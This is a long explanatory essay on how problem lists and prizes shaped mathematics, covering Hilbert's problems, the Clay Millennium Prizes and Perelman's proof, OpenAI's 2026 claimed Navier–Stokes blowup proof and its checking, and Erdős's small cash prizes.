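Post is close to a control case for Hilbert's influence. In the early 1920s, working in the United States from *Principia*, he became convinced that systems of that kind must be incomplete and that some decision problems have no solution, but he did not publish this at the time. In 1936 he described a computing procedure very similar to Turing's without having seen Turing's paper. Church, Turing and Post all arrived at equivalent notions of an algorithm within about a year, so the idea would probably have appeared around then even if Hilbert had spoken about something else in Paris. It is much less certain that it would have appeared without his programme of the 1920s, which had made the questions precise.

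Hilbert's list gave the second problem little more than a name, which later writers attached to results that came out of Hilbert's programme. The tenth problem influenced research more. It gave Davis his subject and probably kept Robinson and Matiyasevich at work longer than a less famous question would have. Tarski's question about the powers of 2 suggests that logicians would have studied Diophantine sets without the list, and after 1936 it was natural to ask whether an algorithm for Diophantine equations could exist. The list most likely redirected a few people and brought the answer forward by some years.

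## The Millennium Prize Problems and Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize Problems in Paris on 24 May 2000. Unlike Hilbert's list, it offered inducement prizes, which a sponsor promises in advance for solving a stated problem, whereas a Fields Medal honours work already done. In 2010 the institute awarded the first of these prizes to the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture, but he turned it down.

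### How the institute chose seven problems

The institute's first president was Arthur Jaffe, the Harvard mathematician who had written *Theoretical Mathematics* with Quinn. In *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* (2006), he describes founding the institute in 1998 with Landon Clay, a Boston businessman. Their first plan was to publish a book of fifty problems, pay $1,000 to the author of each manuscript, and later pick at most twelve of the problems. Andrew Wiles, who had proved Fermat's Last Theorem and sat on the institute's scientific board, advised against an open process because he feared that powerful mathematicians who felt ignored would try to undermine it. The four board members, Jaffe, Wiles, Alain Connes and Edward Witten, therefore chose the problems in private, with advice from colleagues they trusted.

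In the autumn of 1999 each board member listed important, difficult questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. As Jaffe remembers it, the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture were on every list. The board added the other problems one at a time by telephone. It usually preferred the simplest form of a question, so it included the Poincaré conjecture rather than William Thurston's much broader conjecture, which implies it. Jaffe admits that personal taste played a part and that another board would have chosen differently.

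The oldest of the seven problems is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, and the newest is P versus NP, from 1971. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose proposed answers it can quickly check. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts how many independent rational solutions certain cubic equations have, and the Hodge conjecture is about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. The Yang–Mills problem is to construct a rigorous version of a theory that physicists use for subatomic particles and to prove that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The seventh problem is the Poincaré conjecture.

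In *The Millennium Prize Problems* (2005), the institute contrasted its purpose with Hilbert's, saying that its aim was "not to define new challenges" but to record some of the hardest questions mathematicians were already struggling with. It also wanted to recognise historic achievements, to show the public that mathematics still had important unsolved problems, and to stress the importance of working on the deepest ones. Only the last of these aims concerns what mathematicians should work on. The board deliberately chose questions that many people had already tried to answer, so its list could hardly redirect anyone to a neglected subject. At most it could bring more people, or more persistent ones, to famous problems.

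Jaffe told Harvard Magazine that the work on Hilbert's problems had "determined the course of twentieth-century mathematics". The magazine's article, *Stubborn Theorems*, reported that the institute had no such lofty goals for its own list, and named Hilbert's challenge as Jaffe's inspiration. But according to Jaffe, the board realised only in November 1999, with the selection already under way, that it ought to announce the problems in Paris in 2000.

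The size of the prize was also a late decision, made for publicity. Jaffe had planned a fund that would grow each year, so that an early solver would receive a modest sum and a late one much more. Then the publisher Faber & Faber offered $1 million for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture within two years, to promote a book. Jaffe worried that it would draw attention from the institute's prize, and in April 2000 he proposed a fixed $7 million instead. He thought the institute was unlikely to have to pay much of it soon. Faber, which had insured its prize, never had to pay it. This suggests that a large sum and a short deadline do little for a problem that nobody knows how to attack.

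### The rules for an award

Under its current rules, the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* of September 2018, the institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly. A solver must normally publish in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute and then wait at least two years, during which the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute judges this partly from the articles, conferences and awards devoted to the solution. If it considers the solution worth detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The earliest anyone can collect a prize for the proofs announced in 2026, including the one for the Navier–Stokes problem, is therefore the second half of 2028.

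Either a proof or a disproof can win the prize for P versus NP and for Navier–Stokes. For the other problems, a counterexample can win if the institute decides that it effectively settles the question. If the problem remains open after being reworded to exclude a special case, whoever found the counterexample may receive a smaller sum. Under these rules, it is much clearer what counts as a solution than it was for Hilbert's problems, though the institute has the final say on every decision and does not have to explain it.

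### What Poincaré asked

Henri Poincaré posed his question in 1904, four years after Hilbert's lecture. It is about three-dimensional shapes that are finite in size and have no edges. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional example. One can shrink any loop of string on this surface to a point without lifting it off, but on the surface of a doughnut, a loop that goes around the hole gets stuck.

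The three-sphere is the three-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface: the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre in four-dimensional space. Topologists treat two shapes as the same if their points can be matched continuously, so a dented sphere still counts as a sphere. Poincaré asked whether a three-dimensional shape must be a three-sphere if it is simply connected, meaning that every loop in it can shrink to a point. The conjecture is that it must.

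Many able topologists tried to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and others tried to disprove it. Stephen Smale proved the corresponding statement for spheres of five or more dimensions in 1961, and Michael Freedman later proved it for four. Both won Fields Medals for this work, long before the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prize money. The three-dimensional case remained open. Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional shape can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. This geometrization conjecture includes the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture as a special case, so proving it would settle both.

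### Hamilton's flow and where it got stuck

The approach that eventually worked came from Richard Hamilton, an American geometer. In an autobiographical note of 2011 for the Shaw Prize, he dates its beginnings to the mid-1970s. His idea was to deform a shape gradually until it became regular enough to recognise. The metric *g* is the rule that gives distances inside a shape, and Hamilton let it change with time *t* according to the equation

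∂*g*/∂*t* = −2 Ric

where Ric, the Ricci tensor, measures how the shape curves. Distances shrink in directions where this curvature is positive and grow where it is negative. The process resembles the way heat spreads through a metal bar until the temperature is even, and geometers call it the Ricci flow.

For a round three-sphere of radius *r*, the equation makes *r*² fall by 4 per unit of time. A sphere of radius 2 stays round as it shrinks and vanishes at time 1. Hamilton proved in 1982 that any simply connected three-dimensional shape whose Ricci curvature is positive everywhere becomes rounder and rounder under the flow when continually rescaled to the same size, so it must have been topologically a sphere from the start.

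Other shapes cause trouble. One example is a dumbbell with two round ends of radius 2 and a long neck of radius 1. In three dimensions, a slice through the neck is an ordinary sphere, and the square of its radius falls by only 2 per unit of time. The neck still closes first, at about time 1/2, when the ends have a radius of roughly 1.4. The curvature in the neck then becomes infinite and the equation breaks down, which mathematicians call a singularity.

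The geometer Shing-Tung Yau suggested to Hamilton that such pinching could help, because it would break a complicated shape into simpler ones. Hamilton developed a procedure called surgery, in which one stops the flow just before a neck closes, cuts the neck, caps the two open ends and restarts the flow. *An Illustrated Introduction to the Ricci Flow* (2022) dates the procedure to 1993. It worked on a class of four-dimensional shapes, but Hamilton could not make it work in three dimensions because he did not know what all the singularities looked like.

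Mathematicians study a developing singularity by magnifying the region near it until its curvature has a standard size, and repeating this at later and later times to see what shape emerges in the limit. The method fails if the region collapses, becoming so thin in some direction that a three-dimensional shape no longer emerges. Bounding the curvature does not prevent this. A sheet of paper, for example, has no intrinsic curvature even when rolled into a very narrow tube. Hamilton recalls explaining his programme to Perelman and stressing how important it was to avoid collapse.

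The Clay Mathematics Institute had no idea that the problem was close to a solution. When John Milnor wrote its account of the conjecture in 2000, it was unclear whether the conjecture was true or which method might decide it. The institute acknowledged in its award statement that only a later version of Milnor's article, from 2004, mentioned differential equations (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2010). A newcomer who took up the conjecture because of the list would not have learned about Hamilton's method from the official description.

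### What Perelman added

Perelman posted the first of three online preprints, *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, on 11 November 2002. In it he defined a quantity that never decreases under the Ricci flow and called it entropy, by analogy with physics. If a region collapsed, the entropy would have to fall far below its starting value, so no region can collapse within a finite time. More precisely, if the curvature in a ball of radius *r* has stayed below about 1/*r*², the ball's volume is at least *κr*³, where *κ* is a positive number that depends only on the initial shape and how long the flow has run. An ordinary ball has a volume of about 4.2*r*³. Perelman wrote that ruling out collapse removed the "major stumbling block" in Hamilton's approach. He could then show that regions of very high curvature come in only a few forms, such as a neck or a neck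 with a cap at one end.

The second preprint, *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*, followed on 10 March 2003. In it, Perelman (2003) pointed out that Hamilton's argument about surgery contained an unjustified statement, which Perelman had been unable to fix. His own version used two very different scales. Below the larger one, every highly curved region has a standard form, and he cut necks only at a much smaller radius. He also had to rule out infinitely many singularities in a finite time. If they came after one second, then another half second, then another quarter and so on, the flow would never get past two seconds. Each surgery removes at least a certain amount of volume, so only finitely many can happen in any finite time.

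In the third preprint, of 17 July 2003, Perelman showed that a simply connected shape disappears completely after a finite time. Every piece that disappeared was a sphere, and reversing the surgeries joins these spheres with tubes, which always produces another sphere. The original shape was therefore a sphere too, as Poincaré had conjectured. Perelman also claimed to prove geometrization, by studying how the flow changes other shapes over a long time.

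Perelman relied heavily on his predecessor's work. In their book *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*, John Morgan and Gang Tian note that his argument uses nearly all the earlier results on the flow in three dimensions. But in 2000 the programme was stalled by an obstacle that none of the people who had worked on it for years had overcome.

### Did the prize motivate Perelman?

| Date | Event |
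|---|---|
| 1982 | Hamilton publishes his first theorem on the Ricci flow |
| 1992–95 | Perelman spends three academic years in the United States |
| 1996 | Perelman writes to Hamilton, and refuses a prize from the European Mathematical Society |
| November 1998 | The Clay Institute's directors approve a problems project in outline |
| 24 May 2000 | The institute announces the seven problems and the $7 million |
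| November 2002 to July 2003 | Perelman posts his three preprints |
| 2005 | Perelman resigns from the Steklov Institute in St Petersburg |
| 2006 | Perelman declines the Fields Medal |
| 18 March 2010 | The institute awards him the Millennium Prize |
| 1 July 2010 | Perelman refuses it |

The dates make it very unlikely that the prize attracted Perelman to the problem. The letter to Hamilton, which Columbia Magazine mentions in its account of the proof, shows that Perelman was already thinking about the programme four years before the announcement. He also did not need the institute's money to do the work, since a footnote to his first preprint says that he had lived partly on savings from his American visits. The prize could have made him work faster in the thirty months between the announcement and that preprint, but nothing he said or did suggests it. He was also trying to prove geometrization,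 which went beyond the listed problem and carried no extra reward.

His refusals fit this picture. Nautilus' *Purest of the Purists* quotes him as saying about the Fields Medal that if the proof was correct "then no other recognition is needed", and that he did not want to be on display like an animal in a zoo. The medal's citation praised his insights into the Ricci flow and did not name the Poincaré conjecture. When he turned down the million dollars, the Associated Press (2010), citing Interfax, reported that he considered his contribution no greater than Hamilton's. According to Nautilus, he answered "I have all I want" through a closed door.

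Perelman's refusal of the Millennium Prize in 2010 is weaker evidence about his motives in 2001 than the earlier dates are, because he had changed in the meantime. In his 2005 resignation letter, quoted in Business Standard's review of Masha Gessen's biography of him, he wrote that he had been "disappointed in mathematics". But he had also refused a prize in 1996, while he was still working on the problem.

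Perelman's complaint about Hamilton shows a problem with any prize for a single solution. Hamilton had spent about twenty years building the method, but the institute gave the award to Perelman, who completed it. The institute's 2018 rules allow an award to include the author of crucial earlier work. They also keep its deliberations private for fifty years unless its boards agree to release them, so historians may not learn until 2060 how the 2010 committee weighed Hamilton's share.

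### Checkers, amateurs and students

Perelman may have been indifferent to the prize while other people were not. His preprints were terse, and Science News reported in *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted* that dozens of mathematicians spent several years filling in the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting notes in 2003 and published a refereed version in 2008. Morgan and Tian's book came out in 2007. Jaffe and Quinn had warned that mathematicians have little reason to finish a proof that somebody else has sketched and claimed. Perhaps the million dollars made this proof important enough to be an exception.

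The institute did help by publishing Morgan and Tian's book in its own series. But mathematicians had been finding errors in claimed proofs of the conjecture for decades before there was any prize. In April 2002 they also quickly found a fundamental flaw in a five-page attempt by M. J. Dunwoody, according to the online encyclopedia MathWorld (2003). Mathematicians checked Perelman's proof of geometrization too, although the institute had left it off its list, and a European team published a different argument for the last step. Geometrization is the closest thing here to a control case, and it suggests that the importance of the results was enough to attract checkers. The comparison is imperfect because the two proofs overlap so much that anyone who checked one had done much of the work for the other.

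Some of the people who filled in the details expected recognition. Columbia Magazine recounts a quarrel between Yau and *The New Yorker*, which had reported that he claimed some of the credit for two of his students who wrote up a proof. Yau's lawyer accused *The New Yorker* of defamation and demanded an apology. Whether or not the report was accurate, the disputed credit was for completing Hamilton's programme, which would have been valuable even without the million-dollar prize.

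The effect on the public is much easier to establish because it was immediate. Jaffe describes a front-page photograph in *Le Monde*, a news agency story in several hundred American newspapers, and so many visitors to the institute's website that its server failed. The American Mathematical Society took over the pages and soon worried about its own site. In less than a year, more than six hundred letters, emails and manuscripts arrived from people who claimed they could solve at least one of the problems. The editor of a number theory journal told the *Boston Globe* that at times he was getting almost more "crank stuff" than legitimate work. Jaffe thinks famous problems had always drawn amateurs and that the publicity focused their attention. He adds that the submissions later subsided, so the burden on editors was probably temporary.

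The evidence that the prizes influenced researchers and students is weak. Jaffe wrote in 2006 that the challenge had clearly had a "resounding impact" on the number of papers, lectures and conferences about fundamental questions, but he gave no figures and did not compare the listed problems with others. His view of its effect on students came from conversations with undergraduates, which he acknowledged were limited evidence. He had also run the project, so his account of its planning is more reliable than his judgment of its success.

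Perelman's proof itself set off a surge of interest in the Ricci flow, as *An Illustrated Introduction to the Ricci Flow* notes, so counting papers on the Poincaré conjecture would not separate the list's influence from the proof's. Comparing the other six problems with unlisted questions of similar standing, such as Goldbach's conjecture, would be a better test. Jaffe's impression may be right, but a rise in papers that mention a Millennium problem could also mean that researchers name the problems more often without changing what they work on.

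The Clay Mathematics Institute eventually used the million dollars Perelman refused to set up the Poincaré Chair at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris, which funds promising mathematicians for six months or a year. *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run*, in Scientific American, says this is probably a better way to encourage mathematics than giving a large sum to one person, though its writer admits to bias because her spouse held one of the positions.

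## The Navier–Stokes problem and the AI proof announced in 2026

Perelman was thinking about Hamilton's programme years before the Clay Institute published its list. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a second Millennium problem, which the company says it chose directly from the list.

### Four versions of one question

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous and not as a crowd of molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

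∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f* and ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity and *f* is any external force, such as stirring. The term (*u*·∇)*u* describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion. The viscosity term evens out differences in velocity. Mathematicians want to know whether concentration can ever overcome this smoothing and make the speed somewhere infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

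The official statement of the problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, has four versions, and a proof of any one would settle it.

| Version | Setting | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A flow that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth, possibly zero | Some starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |
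| D | A flow that repeats in every direction | Smooth, possibly zero | The same |

Versions A and C could both be true, because a fluid might always stay smooth without an outside force and still blow up under a carefully chosen one. Howlett (2026) writes in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts state the problem without the force because they assume it makes no difference to the answer. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that this leaves the unforced versions open.

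### How OpenAI chose the problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all six open ones and a few other important questions. Many copies of the model, or agents, worked in groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored version of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

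The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found an unforced blowup there in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

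A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship public model, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) across all the problems, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, more than half of the output went to other problems, and the run solved one of the six problems on the list.

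OpenAI's stated purpose was to show how fast its models were improving. A famous list of unsolved problems suits that purpose because outsiders already accept that the problems are hard. The prize money can't have been the attraction. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it, and ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, gives an unattributed estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity.

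The rumour was also wrong. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium problem.

### The work already under way

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years looking for blowups that use the neglected force term. The mathematician Terence Tao credits them with developing the approach, which he described in a post on the day of OpenAI's announcement (Tao 2026). They add small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow, which amplifies them exponentially until they dominate it, and then the process repeats with finer ripples. With Fan Zheng, they obtained a blowup for equations with much weaker viscosity than Navier–Stokes. Their forces were too rough for the Clay problem, which requires a smooth force.

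Buckmaster took up this approach about a year before the announcement, working with Alpöge and several AI models. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They checked it in Lean and released it on 7 September, earlier than planned and before they could make the write-up readable.

Press accounts differ on which tools they used. Howlett mentions only Anthropic's models. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that they used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, running Codex mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference matters because drafting a proof in Codex sends the draft to OpenAI.

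According to Howlett and Willison, Buckmaster complained that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. When he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions, OpenAI told him it had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He did not claim to know that the company had used their data.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It acknowledges the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

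Both sides therefore agree that the rumour came first, but they disagree about what it contained, which affects how much credit the pair should get. If OpenAI heard only that somebody had solved a problem, it would have learned that the problem was ready to be solved, but if it also heard that the solution used a force, it would have known where to look. Giving C and D to separate groups of agents is consistent with either account, since a careful team would have tried all four versions anyway.

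### How the proof works

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, have rewritten OpenAI's argument for human readers and claim no original contribution. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) constructs the collapsing flow at the centre of the proof, and *Part II* (November 2026) explains the rest.

The flow is a column of fluid that spirals inwards. If *s* is the time left before the singularity, the column's radius shrinks like √*s* and its top speed grows slightly faster than 1/√*s*. When *s* falls to a hundredth of its value, the radius falls tenfold and the speed rises about tenfold. The column's length shrinks almost as fast as its radius, so its volume falls nearly a thousandfold. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so the column's energy falls nearly tenfold. The speed can therefore become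 infinite while the energy stays finite.

The column alone does not satisfy the equations. Some transfer of momentum is missing in a ring around its core, and the missing amount grows without limit as the column collapses. An external force that made up the difference would also become infinite, which version C doesn't allow.

OpenAI's construction supplies the missing momentum with rapidly oscillating pulses of fluid in the ring. The velocity in a pulse averages to zero, as a cosine wave does, but the momentum it transfers depends on the product of two velocity components, which can have a nonzero average, just as a squared cosine averages one half. Pulses of the right strength can therefore transfer the amount needed. Differences in speed within the column first amplify each pulse, and then viscosity damps it, so it lasts only a short time. The pulses can transfer momentum only in a limited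 range of directions, so the column must have a shape that needs only those directions. Each round of pulses introduces smaller errors, which the next round reduces. After infinitely many rounds, the remaining error is smooth right up to the singularity, and that error is the external force.

Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society (2026) described the proof's strategy as closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. In both, a flow amplifies fine oscillations and the goal is a smooth force. But Lei and Ren note that the earlier constructions build the blowup from finer and finer layers, while OpenAI's pulses support a collapsing column that the proof has already constructed. The technique of using oscillations to produce a required average stress comes from another line of research, which Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi developed for the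 Euler equations. OpenAI's agents could read the literature, and they seem to have combined several existing ideas.

### What people have checked

On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described its prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute had made no award by early December. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules predate modern AI, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. The same report says that people have not yet verified OpenAI's proof as confidently as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

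The Lean check is strong evidence for the theorem but much weaker evidence for OpenAI's accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not match. In one step, the paper bounds a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the Lean code needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different argument. The extra derivative is not a problem when every function involved is smooth, and the Lean proof works with the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

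Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would strengthen the case for the theorem, but a reader who finds a gap in the written proof could not assume that the code fills it. Lei and Ren's account matters because it follows OpenAI's written construction, simplifying some steps, and so provides an independent reading of the argument that Lean may not have covered.

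### The objection to the force

Some mathematicians objected to the use of a force. *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that OpenAI's proof was controversial because the central question is whether the equations can break down without a force acting on the fluid. The objection affects how much mathematicians have learned about fluids but, under the institute's wording, not whether C is settled.

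Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, found that one cannot simply remove the force from OpenAI's construction. They showed that a flow with the same perfectly symmetrical core and the same limits on growth does not blow up if the force is zero or analytic near the singular point. They did not check OpenAI's proof. Their result is striking because the blowup needs the force even in Lei and Ren's version, where the force near the singular point fades faster than any power of the shrinking scale.

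Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, built on OpenAI's solution to show that, for a fluid initially at rest, forces that cause a blowup lie arbitrarily close to any smooth force. The result holds only for a fairly loose measure of closeness and depends on OpenAI's theorem being correct.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a blowup without any force. If their proof holds, it disproves A and proves C, with the force set to zero. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls their result stronger than OpenAI's. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then argued that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,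 considers the general strategy clear but says the paper needs more work to become a properly written proof. The paper comes with a Lean formalisation, but five days after the announcement Hindustan Times reported that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

### The list's share of the credit

OpenAI's account is unusually direct evidence that a problem list influenced what researchers worked on. Historians have to guess why Bieberbach took up Hilbert's eighteenth problem, but OpenAI has said that it tried every open problem on the Clay list. Its researchers then chose Navier–Stokes from the six because the Euler result suggested it was within reach. The Clay Institute also said that recent breakthroughs in the field had raised hopes of a solution.

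It is harder to say what would have happened without the list. Alpöge and Buckmaster were already working on forced blowups, and they claimed an unforced one eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents finished. The short gap suggests that OpenAI brought the answer forward by months at most, but it is weak evidence of when the pair would have finished on their own, because they knew of OpenAI's result by then and were racing to publish. The Navier–Stokes problem was also famous long before 2000, since Jean Leray had proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, without showing that they stay smooth.

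The wording of the problem may have mattered more than its place on the list. Because Fefferman allowed a force in statements C and D, a forced blowup counts as a full solution. If he had asked only the unforced question, OpenAI's proof would have been an important partial result, and its agents would have had to continue. The wording may also have encouraged Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Howlett writes that they concentrated on a term in the equations as the Clay problem states them, though he does not quote them on their reasons.

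On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November, although they said they did not fully understand its 1,147-page written version. Also on 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the space a rotating needle sweeps out, and a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. Neither is a Millennium problem, so the company would probably have found hard targets without the institute's list.

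The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped choose the Millennium problems, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans", mathematicians would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the work lacked people more than ideas, and a famous list with a million-dollar prize ought to have attracted them. Yet in the 26 years after the institute listed the problem, nobody completed Balaban's programme until OpenAI assigned its model to it.

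## Erdős's problems and his small cash prizes

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems and promised small rewards from his own money, whereas the Clay Institute's board chose seven problems in private and offered $1 million for each. For years Erdős lived out of a suitcase, staying with one mathematician after another, and he shared his problems in papers, letters and conversations.

He also matched problems to people. When he met Lajos Pósa, a Hungarian schoolboy of about twelve, he asked him to show that if one picks *n* + 1 of the numbers from 1 to 2*n*, two of them have no common factor. Pósa quickly saw that two of the numbers must be consecutive, and within a few years he and Erdős were writing papers together. Because Erdős posed problems in person, he could judge what the listener was able to do, which Hilbert could not do for readers of his printed list. But this also makes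 it hard to separate the influence of Erdős's problems from that of his company, just as it is hard to separate the influence of Hilbert's problems from that of his teaching in Göttingen.

### What a price meant

The habit of offering prizes for problems came from the Polish cafés of the early twentieth century, where mathematicians offered a bottle of wine or a meal for an answer to a new question. Ronald Graham, a close friend who later managed Erdős's prizes, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) that Erdős would describe something he couldn't solve and add, "Maybe it's a $25 problem or possibly a $100 problem." The prizes ranged from a few dollars to several thousand.

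Erdős set each prize according to how difficult or important he thought the problem was, and he sometimes raised it if the problem remained unsolved. For example, he raised the prize for a conjecture on colouring graphs (networks of points joined by lines), which he made with Vance Faber and László Lovász, from $50 to $500. In an essay quoted on the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, he divided problems into marshmallows, which give a moment's pleasure, and acorns, which need deep new ideas and can grow into something large. He could not guarantee that his favourite problems were acorns, but he thought a problem might be one if the best mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades, which was often why he had offered a cash reward for it.

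On his website about the problems, Bloom treats the prize as a reasonable guide to a problem's interest or difficulty, but warns that Erdős was not always consistent. When Adamczewski and Bloom chose the most interesting open problems for their test of AI systems, they included many with no prize and left out some with large ones.

Erdős joked that his larger prizes broke the minimum-wage law, given the hours they took to earn. Winners often framed the cheque instead of cashing it. A cheque signed by Erdős proved that its owner had solved a problem Erdős had tried and failed to solve, and a $25 cheque was worth more as proof of this than as money. After Erdős died in 1996, Graham could offer winners a choice between a cheque Erdős had signed in advance, to frame, and one they could cash.

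According to its *Erdős Problems*, the Combinatorics Foundation now honours a reward "within reason" if Erdős documented it in a publication and the solution has appeared in a reputable refereed journal, but it has no legal duty to pay. In 2017 Graham declined to pay for a near-proof of a $500 conjecture about convex polygons because it would then be "hard to know where to draw the line". Erdős had been more relaxed about partial answers. According to the Erdős Problems website, he gave Jeff Kahn a $100 "consolation prize" for proving an approximate version of the colouring conjecture.

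### Long progressions in dense sets

An arithmetic progression is a run of evenly spaced numbers, such as 7, 10, 13, 16. In 1936 Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that dense sets of whole numbers must contain long ones. The conjecture implies, for example, that if *N* is large enough, any selection of 1% of the numbers from 1 to *N* must include a progression of three terms, or four, or a hundred. Erdős eventually offered $1,000 for a proof.

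Klaus Roth proved the three-term case in 1953. A random set of density *δ* contains many three-term progressions. Roth showed that a set with none must differ from a random set in a way that matches some regular wave, so it is noticeably denser than *δ* on some shorter progression. He then repeated the argument inside that progression. Each round raises the density by at least a fixed multiple of *δ*². Density cannot exceed 1, so the rounds must end, and they can end only if the set contains a three-term progression.

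The method fails for four terms. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are evenly spaced, then *a*² − 3*b*² + 3*c*² − *d*² is always zero. For example, 1, 4, 7 and 10 give 1 − 48 + 147 − 100 = 0. A set defined by a condition on squares can therefore look random when tested against every wave and still have an unusual number of four-term progressions.

Endre Szemerédi proved the four-term case in 1969 and the whole conjecture in 1975, with an intricate argument that did not use waves. One of its steps grew into the regularity lemma. With this lemma, a mathematician can divide the points of any large graph into a limited number of groups so that, between almost every two groups, the lines are spread nearly as evenly as if they had been placed at random. The limit depends only on how even the spread has to be, not on the size of the graph. A small table of densities can therefore stand in for a huge, messy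 graph, and the lemma became one of the standard tools of graph theory.

Hillel Furstenberg gave another proof of the theorem in 1977 using the theory of dynamical systems, and Timothy Gowers later gave one that extended Roth's method by replacing the waves with more complicated functions. In 2004 Ben Green and Terence Tao used the theorem to prove that the prime numbers contain arbitrarily long progressions. Erdős had offered a larger prize of $5,000 for a stronger conjecture, which would cover any set whose reciprocals add up to infinity. According to Erdős Problems, he thought it the "only way to approach" the question about primes, but the conjecture is still open.

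### The discrepancy problem

The discrepancy problem dates from the 1930s and carried a $500 prize. Erdős asked whether, in every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, the sum of the entries at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on can be made as far from zero as one likes by choosing the step *d* and the stopping point. The alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … keeps its total between 0 and 1 for step 1, but for step 2 every entry is −1, so the total falls without limit.

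Other sequences keep their totals small for much longer. In one, the entry at each position is +1 if the position's last nonzero digit in base 3 is 1, and −1 if it is 2. The first *n* entries add up to the number of 1s in *n* written in base 3, so the total first reaches 10 at position 29,524. Adding up the same number of entries at any other step, such as every second or every third entry, changes at most the sign of the total. A proof therefore had to work even for sequences whose totals grow extremely slowly.

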